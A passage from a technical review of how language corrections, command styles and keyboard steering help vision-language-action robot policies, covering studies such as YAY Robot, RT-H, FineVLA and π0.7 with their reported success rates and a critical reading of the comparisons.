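| Gives the command at the start of a new run | The robot now follows it | It can't follow the command from the middle of another task |
| Uses different words or points to the object | The robot now does the right thing | It didn't know the phrase |
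| Nudges the arm in the right direction without words | The robot finishes the task | It has the skill, but the words didn't have the right effect |
| Tries all of these | The robot still fails | It lacks the skill, or the task is too hard for the hardware |

### Training on more kinds of commands

One remedy for unknown phrases is to teach the policy several ways of asking for the same thing. The steerable policy learned from Bridge, a dataset of demonstrations on a WidowX arm with about 38,000 task labels. Software found the objects and the gripper in each video and worked out the direction of movement. Gemini 2.0 then divided the demonstrations into 206,000 subtasks and described each one in several ways, which produced nearly two million commands without any new demonstrations.

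The commands come in six styles:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "move left" |
| Gripper path | "move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂]" |
| Point | "grasp the object at [x, y]" |
| Combination | "move left to the carrot at [x, y]" |

During training, the software picks one of the matching commands at random for each image, so the policy learns that "reach for the carrot" and "move left" can lead to the same movement. Positions are written as text too, so any model that writes text can use them. A human operator can type a placeholder and click on the camera image to fill in the numbers.

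Operators who could use every style succeeded almost every time. When the developers then limited them to one style at a time, each style still did better than repeating the original task label. Motion phrases worked best overall and suited spatial tasks, while positions suited unfamiliar objects. Task and subtask commands were never the best style, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for an object common in the training data.

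A failed command is therefore a reason to change the kind of command, not just the wording. If "grasp the screw" fails, "pick up the screw" will probably fail too, because the policy hasn't learned the word "screw". "Move up and left" or a point on the image avoids that word.

### How models choose between kinds of commands

The developers also tested whether a model could choose as well as a person. They gave Gemini 3.0 a short description of each style's strengths and weaknesses, and the earlier images and commands from the same run. Gemini chose a new command after every 20 robot steps. They left out gripper paths because Gemini wasn't good at writing them.

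Gemini could change its approach after a failure. In one run, a position command sent the arm to the wrong banana, so Gemini switched to a motion command that moved the arm toward the right side of the table. In another, the robot failed to lift a mushroom after a subtask command and a motion command, so Gemini gave the mushroom's position instead.

On ten tasks, most with several steps, the robot completed an average of 84% of the steps when Gemini could use the different command styles, and 64% when it could use only subtask commands. For putting the screw on the plate, the scores were 80% and 30%. Gemini often identified the mistake in both versions, but with subtask commands alone it had no useful way to correct the mistake. When the developers told Gemini not to reason before choosing a command, the average was still 78%, so most of the benefit came from having more kinds of commands.

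A smaller model, trained to write a reason and then a command, succeeded in 84.6% of trials on another set of tasks, compared with 77.5% for ECoT and 50.5% for the standard OpenVLA. The lead over ECoT is small given the number of trials. It was largest in putting a toothbrush, whose name doesn't appear in the training data, on a plate (100% compared with 66.7%) and in reaching an unusually high target (83.3% compared with 58.3%).

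The most common remaining failure was that the high-level model didn't predict how the low-level policy would respond to a command. Sometimes Gemini gave the correct command to start the next step, but the robot picked up the object it had just put down. A command to move away first would have been better, but Gemini rarely generated one.

The method also depends on varied demonstrations, because new labels can only give a user access to movements that are already in the data. The developers say that LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in many of the studies above, has too little variety for this approach.

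### Teaching the details that short labels omit

A label such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify which arm to use, where to grip the cup or from which side to approach it. A user who wants to correct one of these details has to use words that may be rare in the policy's training data. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote much longer instructions for existing demonstrations. They selected 47,159 recordings from ten public datasets, had a vision-language model describe each one step by step, and had people check the descriptions against the videos. The average instruction grew from 9.3 to 96.8 words.

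Hu and colleagues then trained policies on different mixtures of short and detailed instructions. In simulation, an equal mix gave the best result for their largest dataset. On the easy version of the test, the success rate was 86.8% with the equal mix, 71.8% with short instructions alone and 78.3% with detailed instructions alone. On the hard version, the rates were 82.5%, 71.4% and 76.1%, respectively. They suggest that the policy learns the goal from the short instructions and how to reach it from the detailed ones. Short instructions are also closer to how people normally talk to a robot.

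On a real two-armed robot, they tested whether the policy followed particular details. They kept the objects and their positions nearly the same and changed one part of the instruction, such as "red" to "blue" or "right arm" to "left arm". The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit:

| Detail in the instruction | Short instructions | Equal mixture | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
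| Color of the object | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Standing or lying object | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Approach from above or the side | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Left or right arm | 60 | 64 | 60 |

The average, including two general tasks, rose from 49.9 with short instructions to 62.7 with the equal mixture. But the color score of 40 is still low. A policy that ignored color but did everything else perfectly would pick the right object about half the time, so ignoring the word can't be the only problem. Hu and colleagues also saw failures in which the robot chose the right object but gripped it badly or put it in the wrong place.

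The robot did even worse on combinations missing from its training data. When told to use its left hand to put something into the right bowl, it scored 0 with short instructions and 10 with the mixture.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording. Recordings that appear in both training sets differ only in their words, with the same images and actions. But for the largest dataset, the set with short instructions contained all 86,662 recordings, while the detailed set contained only 5,872, which Hu and colleagues had selected for variety. Changing the mixture therefore also changed how often the policy trained on each recording, and some of the improvement may come from that selection.

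### Searching for words that work

A developer who can't retrain the policy, or doesn't want to risk making it worse at other tasks, can still look for words it follows better. A general-purpose model can do some of this without any practice on the robot. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 turn indirect requests such as "The stove needs to be on now" into plain commands such as "turn on the stove". With one policy they hadn't retrained, success on reworded requests rose from 76% to 90%.

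Two sentences that mean the same to a person can produce very different robot movements, so a plain command isn't always the one that works best. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried different wordings on the robot and trained a high-level policy on the successful ones.

They describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices:

- The state is what the robot currently observes, together with the task.
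- An action is a sentence, not a motor command.
- The next state depends on how the frozen low-level policy moves the robot and how the world responds.
- The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

In the notation used so far, the best high-level policy is

$$\pi_h^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_l \circ \pi_h}\big[r(\xi; g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the task, $\xi$ is everything the robot observes during a run, and $r$ is the reward. In $\pi_l \circ \pi_h$, the high-level policy $\pi_h$ chooses the sentences and the low-level policy $\pi_l$ carries them out. Because $\pi_l$ never changes, the search is only over words.

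There are far too many possible sentences to try them all. The researchers started with 50 videos per task of the robot at work, had a model describe each step, and trained a small vision-language model on the descriptions. GPT-5.4 then wrote 16 variations of the whole sequence of commands, for example by changing verbs or the names of objects. The robot tried each variation, and the researchers measured its improvement:

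$$\Delta(z_{0:T}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid z_{0:T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid g, \ldots, g\big]$$

The first term is the success rate with the new sequence of commands $z_{0:T}$, and the second is the success rate when the policy receives the original task at every step. The high-level policy then trained on successful runs that used the best command sequence for each task.

This took 320 trials per task on the real robot, with 10 for each of the 16 sequences and another 20 for each of the best eight.

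Average success rose from 50.0% to 82.5% on the four real tasks used for training, and from 51.2% to 63.8% in the simulated scenes used for training. (Jeong and colleagues report these as relative gains of 65.0% and 24.7%.) The low-level policy did not change, so it could already make many of the movements it had seemed to lack.

The new high-level policy also reacted to changes during a run. In one test, a person took a green cube out of the blue basket after the robot had put it there. With the original instruction, the robot picked up the cube again but put it in the wrong basket. The high-level policy wrote "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot did so.

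Better wording did not help with every task. The researchers also tried 13 new combinations of familiar objects and actions in simulation. Success at putting the soup and the butter in a basket rose from 36% to 88%. But seven combinations failed every time, whether the robot was given the original instruction or the new commands. Either the robot lacked the skill or the search had not found the right words for it.

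### When to leave the instruction alone

New wording can also make a robot perform worse, especially in an unfamiliar scene. Jeong and colleagues trained a second predictor, $\psi$, to estimate from the first image and the task whether their high-level policy would help. If the estimate is too low, the robot keeps the original instruction for the whole run.

They set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit how often a certain error occurs. They collected cases in which the new commands had lowered the success rate and chose a cutoff $\hat{q}_\alpha$ that at most a share $\alpha$ of such cases should pass:

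$$P\big(\psi \geq \hat{q}_\alpha \mid \text{the new commands do harm}\big) \leq \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the system should use its own commands in no more than 10% of the cases in which they do harm. Adjusting the cutoff lowered this rate from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation and from 61.1% to 2.2% on the real robot. The 10% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

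Knowing when to keep the original instructions mattered more than one would expect from the training results. Across all the familiar and unfamiliar scenes in simulation, the original instructions gave an average success rate of 70.0%, and always using the new commands raised it only to 70.9%. Using them only when the predictor indicated a benefit gave 75.0%, and the adjusted cutoff raised this to 76.0%.

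Jeong and colleagues didn't test corrections from people, but a person who rewords a working instruction may also make the robot fail, and has no such predictor to warn them.

### Teaching the policy to use remarks about movement

Some corrections, such as "push right, slightly", don't describe a task. When Zhang and colleagues added such corrections to a policy's instruction, the policy performed even worse under drift, a constant error in its movements, because it had learned to follow only task descriptions.

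The policy reacted to the extra text but not to its meaning. Opposite advice changed its planned movement in the same way. Even without drift, adding a 38-word note with no useful content lowered success from 96% to 51%. A user who keeps talking to such a robot may therefore make it perform worse, even if everything they say is correct.

The RoboThink system replaces the instruction when the advice is a new task, but puts advice about movement into a separate feedback text, which the policy has to learn to use.

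In RoboThink, a model, Claude Opus 5.5, makes the corrections instead of a person. It estimates the direction and rough size of the drift from recent images and the table of commanded and actual movements. A fixed template then turns the estimate into text such as "Push back moderately to the robot's right", so the policy never receives the model's own sentences.

For training, the researchers used a form of DAgger with the model as the expert. If $a_k$ is the policy's planned movement and $\hat{\delta}_k$ is the model's estimate of the drift, the policy learns to produce

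$$a'_k = a_k - \hat{\delta}_k$$

when it receives the matching feedback. If the arm drifts left, for example, the corrected plan aims further to the right.

The policy could often guess the corrected movement from the images and ignore the feedback. The training data therefore also paired the same situation with feedback about a different drift and the movement that would correct it. The policy could get both examples right only by using the feedback.

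It also mattered which part of the network received the text. The main policy in these tests has one module that processes the scene as a video model would and another that produces the movement. Feedback confused the video module, so the best version sent it only to the action module. The table shows success rates as the researchers added each part of the method:

| Version | Same drift on every axis | Random drift |
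|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9% | 42% |
| Feedback added to the instruction, no training | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, both modules receive the feedback | 2% | 42% |
| Trained, only the action module receives it | 22% | 53% |
| With markers separating instruction and feedback | 47% | 56% |
| With different feedback for the same situation | 82% | 80% |
| With eight times as many training runs | 87% | 84% |

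The method also worked with GR00T N1.7, a VLA, though less well. Its success under random drift rose from 24% to 70%.

The choice of words still mattered. On a simulated two-armed robot, the policy followed feedback poorly when the feedback named joints by number, as in "left joint 3", and much better when it used names such as "elbow" and "waist". Its score for following feedback rose from 0.36 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the movement changed in exactly the direction described and 0 means no relation.

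Without any drift, success fell from 96% to 89%, because the model sometimes flagged a problem that didn't exist. The robot also stands still for about eight seconds each time it queries the model. A typical successful run took 55 seconds, compared with 11 for the policy alone.

This kind of error could also be corrected without words. Subtracting the model's estimate from the untrained policy's actions gave 84% success when the drift was the same on every axis and 93% when it was random. This method requires knowing in advance how the error affects the motor commands, while the trained policy learns how to apply the advice.

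All of these tests ran in simulation, and no person gave feedback about movement. The templates used different phrases in training and testing, so the policy didn't just memorize sentences. But a person might say "you're a bit off" without giving a direction, and a model would have to turn that into feedback the policy can use.

### Steering without words

Chan and Kao let the user influence the robot's actions directly, so the correction doesn't depend on the robot following words. Their method works with π0-FAST, a VLA that generates each action chunk as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. The early tokens describe the overall shape of the movement, and the later ones add fine detail.

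When a user presses a key for one of six directions, the software calculates a short movement in that direction and turns it into tokens. It puts the first few of these into the action chunk, and the policy writes the rest:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \tilde{x}_i & \text{for the first } w \text{ tokens} \\ \text{sampled from } \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, o, g) & \text{for the rest} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is a token from the user's movement, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before position $i$. Inserting these movement tokens resembles editing a reasoning chain, since everything the policy generates afterwards depends on them. But the inserted tokens are already part of the movement, so the correction doesn't depend on the policy interpreting words.

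When the instruction didn't say which of four blocks to pick up, inserting one token led the robot to the intended block in 38% of trials, and inserting two did so in every trial. With six tokens, the arm took a less direct path and sometimes overshot. Tokens inserted later in the series had less influence on which block the robot chose.

In the test with the green cube and the long blue block, success rose from 0% to 100% for both instructions, with the user supplying less than a quarter of the tokens. The policy could pick up both blocks, so it had failed because of how it responded to the instruction.

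Seven people then used the keyboard to help the robot with two household tasks, after up to three practice trials for each:

| Task | Measure | Policy alone | With a user's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a drawer and close it | Completed trials | 10.0% | 72.5% |
| Swap two sponges, using an empty plate | Share of the three moves completed | 16.7% | 93.8% |

The policy alone never completed the sponge task. It has no memory of earlier images, so the user had to keep track of where each sponge started. In the drawer task, users guided the gripper behind the drawer and then pushed forward, and the policy adjusted the movement so that the drawer closed gently.

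Chan and Kao didn't test how well people could do the tasks with the same six keys and no policy, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the user. They also didn't compare the keys with spoken corrections. Pressing a key gives no more information than saying "move left", but its effect doesn't depend on whether the policy understands the phrase.

The user has to watch the arm and press keys at the right moments, as with a joystick. The method also needs a policy that generates its actions token by token, which excludes VLAs such as π0 that generate a whole chunk of actions at once. A key press doesn't produce a sentence to store with the image, so it doesn't give a high-level policy an example for learning to choose better words.

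## Training the high-level policy on past corrections

A correction changes only the current run unless developers also train the high-level policy on it. Each training example pairs the person's words with the camera images from that moment, so the policy learns to choose that command itself.

The policy needs the images because a correction that makes one run succeed can make another fail. Kwon and colleagues store a correction without images and replay it at the same point in later runs. When they did this in all 50 runs of a simulated microwave task, the correction fixed 5 of the 9 runs that had failed but caused failures in 8 of the 41 that had succeeded. Getting a policy to retain what a correction expresses and apply it in new situations is an open problem, they say.

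### From a correction to a training example

In YAY Robot, the procedure has five steps:

1. The robot works with its current high-level policy, and a user corrects it whenever something goes wrong.
2. The software stores each correction with the recent camera images, but without motor commands.
3. The developers add these pairs to the original training data.
4. They retrain the high-level policy on the combined data and leave the low-level policy unchanged.
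5. The robot works with the new policy, and the user corrects the mistakes that remain.

For example, the gripper may not be open wide enough to fit around an object, so the user says "open the gripper wider". The software stores this command with images of the gripper and the object at that moment. After retraining, the policy should choose the command in similar scenes without waiting for the user.

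Shi and colleagues also save the two seconds before each intervention, because people need time to react. Suppose the gripper starts to drift past a pen at second 10, and the user says "stop" at second 12. Images from second 12 may show only a gripper that has already missed, while the earlier ones show the drift. The policy could learn to react sooner from the earlier images. However, some of them may show a robot that isn't yet doing anything wrong, which could teach the policy to correct too early.

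### The loss and the rounds of updating

The retraining uses the same cross-entropy loss as the original training, now averaged over both kinds of data:

$$\min_{\pi_h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o_{t-k:t},\,z)\,\sim\,\mathcal{D}\,\cup\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{corr}}}\big[-\log \pi_h(z \mid o_{t-k:t})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the original data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{corr}}$ is the set of corrections, $o_{t-k:t}$ is the recent history of images, and $z$ is the command the person gave. The loss is large when the policy considers that command unlikely. If it gives "open the gripper wider" a probability of 5%, the loss for this example is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5. (These probabilities are invented.)

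Each round adds new corrections and keeps all the earlier ones:

$$\pi_h^{(n+1)} = \text{Train}\Big(\pi_h^{(n)},\;\; \mathcal{D} \cup \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{D}_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}\Big)$$

$\pi_h^{(n)}$ is the policy that the user corrected in round $n$, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}$ contains the corrections from round $i$. After round three, the policy trains on the original data and three sets of corrections. As in DAgger, new data come from the situations that the latest policy encounters. Training still includes the original data so that the policy still handles the ordinary steps of the task.

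The corrections are few compared with the demonstrations:

| | Bag packing | Trail mix | Plate cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Correction segments from all rounds | 2,028 | 292 | 348 |
| Size relative to the original data | 4.9% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Different commands | 120 | 36 | 27 |
| Commands used at least three times | 92 | 17 | 18 |

If each bag-packing segment lasted about four seconds, the average length of a skill, these corrections total a little over two hours of robot time.

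### Why the low-level policy stays frozen

The low-level policy's weights don't change during this training. People don't demonstrate a movement when they give a spoken correction, so the only movements available as training data are the low-level policy's own. Training on them would mostly teach it to repeat what it already does, including its mistakes.

The low-level policy shouldn't need training on the corrections. A live correction works only if the low-level policy can already carry out the command, so the high-level policy just has to learn to choose that command at the right time. Freezing the low-level policy also keeps earlier corrections valid in later rounds, because a command such as "move to the left" still produces the same movement in the same scene.

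Even within the high-level policy, Shi and colleagues retrain only part of the network. The image encoder, which comes from a model trained on images and captions, stays frozen.

### YAY Robot after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the corrections raised the success rate at every stage of all three tasks. These are the rates when the robot worked without help:

| Task and stage | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
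|---|---|---|
| Bag packing, 1 item | 65% | 85–100% |
| Bag packing, 2 items | 20% | 40–65% |
| Bag packing, 3 items | 0% | 20–45% |
| Trail mix, 1 ingredient | 55% | 70–75% |
| Trail mix, 2 ingredients | 35% | 50–55% |
| Trail mix, 3 ingredients | 20% | 35–40% |
| Plate cleaning, plate and sponge ready | 85% | 100% |
| Plate cleaning, gummies removed | 60% | 85% |

The ranges come from adding the published gains to the earlier rates, because Shi and colleagues show the final rates only in a chart. The gains are 20 to 45 percentage points in bag packing, 15 to 20 in trail mix and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. The increase "from 15% to 45%" in their introduction appears to be the range of these gains.

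With 20 trials per evaluation, the result for any one stage is uncertain. For packing all three items, the smallest change that fits the published range is from 0 of 20 trials to 4 of 20. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The improvement in all three tasks is much stronger evidence than the result for any one stage.

Fine-tuning brought the robot close to the level it reached with live corrections. In plate cleaning, the rates were the same. In trail mix, the robot gained 15 to 20 points from fine-tuning and 30 to 45 from a person's live help, possibly because a person can better time a command to prevent a spill.

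In bag packing, Shi and colleagues also measured the success rate after each round. The rates for one, two and three items all rose each round and approached the rates achieved with live corrections.

After fine-tuning, the robot also began to choose corrective commands, which it had rarely done before. It chose "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, "rotate the right gripper clockwise" when an object didn't fit into the bag, and "wiggle" when something got caught. In plate cleaning, it more often chose commands to clean the left, right or bottom of the plate, and it wiped more of the surface.

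Shi and colleagues don't report a control in which the policy trained for longer on the original data alone. Extra training could have contributed to the gains, but it would not easily explain why the robot started using the kinds of commands people had used to correct it.

### Typed corrections and teleoperated corrections

RT-H compares training on corrected phrases with the older method of training on an operator's movements. Belkhale and colleagues collected 240 successful episodes with typed corrections, 30 for each of the eight test tasks, and retrained the model to predict the corrected phrases. For RT-2, which has no phrases to correct, they collected the same number of successful episodes in which an operator took over with virtual-reality equipment. They trained RT-2 on these movements with intervention weighted regression, which gives human interventions extra weight.

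RT-H uses one network for phrases and actions, so its developers can't freeze the low-level policy. They keep it stable by continuing to train on the original data:

| Training data | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| General images and text | 50% |
| Demonstrations, predicting the phrase | 23% |
| Demonstrations, predicting the action | 23% |
| Corrections, predicting the phrase | 4% |

The demonstration dataset is about 300 times as large as the correction dataset, so training uses each correction sample about 50 times as often as each demonstration sample. Otherwise, the corrections would have almost no effect.

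Each version then had ten trials on each of the eight tasks, without human help. The success counts below follow from the published percentages, and the intervals use the Wilson formula:

| Version | Training on corrections | Successes out of 80 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | none | 32 | 40% | 30–51% |
| RT-H-Intervene | typed phrases | 50 | 63% | 52–72% |
| RT-H-InterveneAction | typed phrases and the robot's actions | 39 | 49% | 38–60% |
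| RT-2 | none | 20 | 25% | 17–35% |
| RT-2-IWR | teleoperated actions | 10 | 13% | 7–22% |

The typed corrections added 18 successes. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 7 to 37 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. RT-2 had ten fewer successes with the teleoperated corrections, but the interval for that loss runs from almost zero to 24 points, so the true loss could be very small. The two changes differ by 35 points, with an interval of 16 to 54. These intervals account for chance in the trials, but not for how the result might vary with different tasks or another training run.

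After one round of training, RT-H still fell well short of its success rate with live corrections, which was close to 100%. The training had closed less than half of the original gap.

### Whether words make better training data

Belkhale and colleagues conclude that a robot learns faster from language corrections than from teleoperated ones. In the introduction, they report a 50% advantage over intervention weighted regression, which is the difference between success rates of 63% and 13%. RT-H was already 15 points ahead before either policy trained on corrections, so their discussion of the results rightly focuses on how much each policy's success rate changed.

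The two policies aren't equivalent even when we compare changes. RT-2 had failed every trial on four of the eight tasks, so its operator probably had more to correct. RT-H's main weakness was often choosing the wrong phrase, which typed corrections directly address. In a cleaner test, operators would also teleoperate corrections during RT-H's runs, and the developers would train its low-level policy on those movements.

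Both policies had only one round of corrections and 30 episodes per task. That may be enough to learn to choose better among a few hundred common phrases but too little to learn new movements, which consist of several numbers at every step. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method would perform better with ten times as much data.

The researchers also removed failed episodes from both sets. This keeps bad corrections out of the training data, but the 30 saved episodes in each set may have required different amounts of work. The paper doesn't give the number of discarded attempts or the operators' time. Belkhale and colleagues note that correcting in words can be slower than teleoperation when the arm doesn't respond as intended, for example when it overshoots a bowl. If that happened often, the typed corrections would have taken more work for the same number of episodes.

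They attribute RT-2's decline to the small amount of data, the single round and probably the movements themselves. A person driving the robot may move it in ways that differ from the training data. When the person types a correction instead, the robot's own low-level policy produces the movement, so the actions stay closer to those it has already learned.

Later work supports the idea that how a person takes over from the robot matters. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) addresses the sudden jump in a robot hand's posture when the operator's command doesn't match what the policy was doing. It blends the operator's command with the policy's action instead of switching abruptly. Policies trained on these blended corrections did 19% better on average across three tasks than policies trained on standard teleoperated data. Better equipment and software could therefore remove part of the problem that Belkhale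 and colleagues suspect.

Teleoperated corrections can also work well over more than one round. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot's average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket rose from 6.82% to 50.68% after the first round of corrections and to 79.77% after the second. Each round helped the robot get further into the task, so operators could then correct mistakes in steps it had never reached before.

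The mix of data matters as well. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) found that teleoperated corrections were crucial for folding a cardboard box. Each round added 1 to 1.5 hours of data, and the best mix was 80% earlier data, 10% interventions and 10% from the rest of the corrected runs. Training on interventions alone made the policy worse. The team had recorded the earlier data inside a cage and the interventions outside it, so the policy could associate certain movements with the missing cage instead of with the mistake.

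RT-2's decline is therefore weak evidence against teleoperation in general. Developers of large policies still use it. For example, *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that trains on its own runs and, where available, on expert corrections. The training labels each action as positive or not, and always labels expert corrections as positive, on the assumption that they are good.

### Why adding the robot's actions helped less

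RT-H-InterveneAction trained on both the typed phrases and the movements the robot made while following them. It gained only about 9 points, compared with 23 for the version trained on the phrases alone. With 80 trials each, the difference could be due to chance, but there is a plausible reason for it.

The movements came from RT-H's own low-level policy, not from expert demonstrations. If the robot hesitated after a correct phrase, the policy was trained to reproduce the hesitation. Belkhale and colleagues saw this in the task of closing the pistachio jar. The robot had made very small movements after grasping the lid in the corrected runs, and the retrained policy produced movements close to zero at that point.

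This result also limits the explanation for why typed corrections work better. If movements were good training data just because they resembled what the robot already did, adding them should have helped. The resemblance may keep a correction from doing harm, but the useful new information seems to come from the choice of phrase.

Training on steered movements can still work in other settings. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), users steer a VLA with occasional input, and the developers fine-tune it on a filtered set of these runs. On three real tasks, including hanging up a cup and putting bread into a toaster, each round of steering and fine-tuning raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next.

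Training on phrases made RT-H-Intervene clearly worse at one task, placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl. It often grasped the packet but then kept predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this phrase was slightly too common among the corrections. They say operators could add "move arm up" as the next correction or collect another round of corrections.

### Comparisons since 2024

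No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the RT-H comparison or trained the same policy separately on language corrections and teleoperated corrections of the same mistakes. Several studies test parts of this comparison.

The closest one with an equal amount of data is by Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*. They worked in a simulated kitchen with long tasks on which the robot often stalled, although it could carry out the individual steps. A vision-language model watched the robot and repeatedly replaced the task instruction with the next unfinished step from a prepared list. The researchers kept the successful runs, put the original instruction back in place of the model's words, and fine-tuned the policy on them. They compared this with other ways of filling the same share of the training data:

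| Source of the additional task data | Success without help |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The robot's own successes without help | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that used camera images | 56.8% |
| Successes with a coach that read a description of the scene | 59.3% |

Each rate covers 1,080 runs in kitchens absent from the collected data. The coached runs contained no new movements, so Tao and colleagues froze the part of the network that produces actions and trained only the part that predicts what will happen next. This is similar to retraining how RT-H chooses phrases while preserving its movements.

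When the image-based coach guided the original policy throughout every test run, the success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The same kind of coaching still produced useful training data because the researchers discarded the failed runs.

The result favors language as a source of training data, but the coach was a model rather than a person. The human data were ordinary demonstrations, not teleoperated corrections, which start from the robot's own mistakes. The fine-tuned policy also doesn't produce a next step in words, so the experiment didn't test retraining a high-level policy on corrections.

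By contrast, *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-based method generally did worse than training on the operator's movements. It tested several ways of learning from five to eight interventions per task on the same VLA, including HG-DAgger, which trains on those movements, and its own version of OLAF, in which a model uses language to choose better actions for the moments before an intervention. OLAF did worse because the model's actions were often inaccurate. This is evidence against using a general-purpose model to turn words into motor actions, a step that YAY Robot and RT-H avoid by storing the words themselves.

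HG-DAgger raised success by 40 points when the robot started from the same situation as in the corrections, but it failed to generalize when the objects or the scene changed. Bahety and colleagues got better results by combining both kinds of correction. The operator takes over the robot and also describes the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model turns the movement and the description into a rule that specifies when the correction applies and which movements to avoid. The robot then considers several possible movements and picks the one that best satisfies the rule, without retraining.

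On a simulated coffee-mug task, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections. HG-DAgger reached 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that was after eight corrections or three times as many. Part of the method's advantage may come from using the simulator to predict the result of each possible movement. On a real robot, without those simulator predictions, it still averaged 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

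*π0.5* (2025) is probably the largest system to train its high-level policy on human commands. Expert users chose subtask commands for a household robot in real time, and the robot's learned low-level policy carried them out. These commands made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots, but the model did significantly worse without them. With them, it did better than when a human expert chose the commands during the test. The study doesn't compare this data with teleoperated corrections, and the users directed every step of a task instead of stepping in only when something went wrong.

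## Coaching a robot through new tasks

Most of the corrections described so far were to tasks the robot had practiced. A person can also coach a robot through a task for which nobody has recorded demonstrations, by naming each step as the robot works. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) coached a robot this way to load and unload an air fryer and to toast a bagel. Their model, π0.7, is Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5 and π0.6 and has about five billion parameters.

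### A prompt with optional parts

Coaching works only if the low-level policy follows a person's commands as readily as those of its own high-level policy. π0.7 trains on prompts in which different parts are missing. A full prompt contains:

- the task, such as "peel vegetables"
- the subtask, such as "pick up the peeler"
- subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step
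- details about the recorded run: its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
- the control mode, which determines whether the actions are joint positions or gripper positions

Subgoal images appear in 25% of the training examples. Of these, 30% leave out the subtask, because a picture can often convey the same step in more detail. Another 15% of examples lack all the details about the run. The policy learns to act on whichever parts it receives, so a person can supply the subtask, a high-level policy can generate it, or it can be left out of the prompt.

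In the notation used so far, a command reaches the motors in two steps:

$$G_t \sim p(G \mid o_t, z_t, m) \qquad\qquad A_t \sim \pi_l(A \mid o_{t-T:t},\, g,\, z_t,\, G_t,\, m,\, c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the subtask command, $G_t$ is the set of subgoal images, and $p$ is a separate model that generates $G_t$ from the current camera images. The low-level policy $\pi_l$ also receives recent observations $o_{t-T:t}$, the task $g$, the desired speed and quality $m$, and the control mode $c$. Neither formula depends on who wrote $z_t$.

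The coach's words therefore affect the movement both as text and through the generated picture. For example, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can show the gripper in the right place.

A new command takes effect quickly because, on most of the robots, π0.7 predicts one second of movement at a time but carries out only the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before predicting again. Generating new subgoal images takes about 1.25 seconds, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. For about a second after the command, the policy may therefore be combining the new words with an old subgoal image.

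### The air fryer and the bagel

To load the air fryer, the coach told the robot to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in, and close the air fryer. The coached tasks can take up to five minutes. Ai and colleagues gave a point for each of these results:

| Task | What earned a point | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Load the air fryer | opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in, closing the air fryer | 4 |
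| Unload the air fryer | getting all eight fake fries out, getting all of them onto a plate | 2 |
| Toast a bagel | opening the toaster oven, inserting the bagel, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate, taking out the toast, putting it on the plate | 7 |

Physical Intelligence's web page *π0.7* (2026), which accompanied the paper, describes an attempt without coaching. The robot received only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts, it did part of the task but didn't finish.

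With a coach, π0.7 made much more progress on all three tasks than π0.5 and π0.6 did. According to Ai and colleagues, the older models scored very poorly because they failed to follow the coach's commands. Adding generated subgoal images raised π0.7's scores further. The paper presents these results in bar charts without printed values, and the charts show progress rather than completed tasks. A robot that loads the sweet potato but leaves the air fryer open would score 75%. Ai and colleagues put the success rate for unfamiliar tasks in general at 60% to 80%, compared with often more than 90% for familiar tasks.

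A separate test supports their explanation. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, people gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions, and π0.7 followed significantly more of them than the older models did. But π0.7 also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the optional parts of the prompt. The variety of the data clearly matters. On short unfamiliar tasks, a version trained without the most varied fifth of the robot data did much worse than a version trained without a random fifth.

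Coaching also takes some skill. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a Physical Intelligence researcher recalled an early air fryer experiment in which the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of rewording the instructions.

### What "unseen" means

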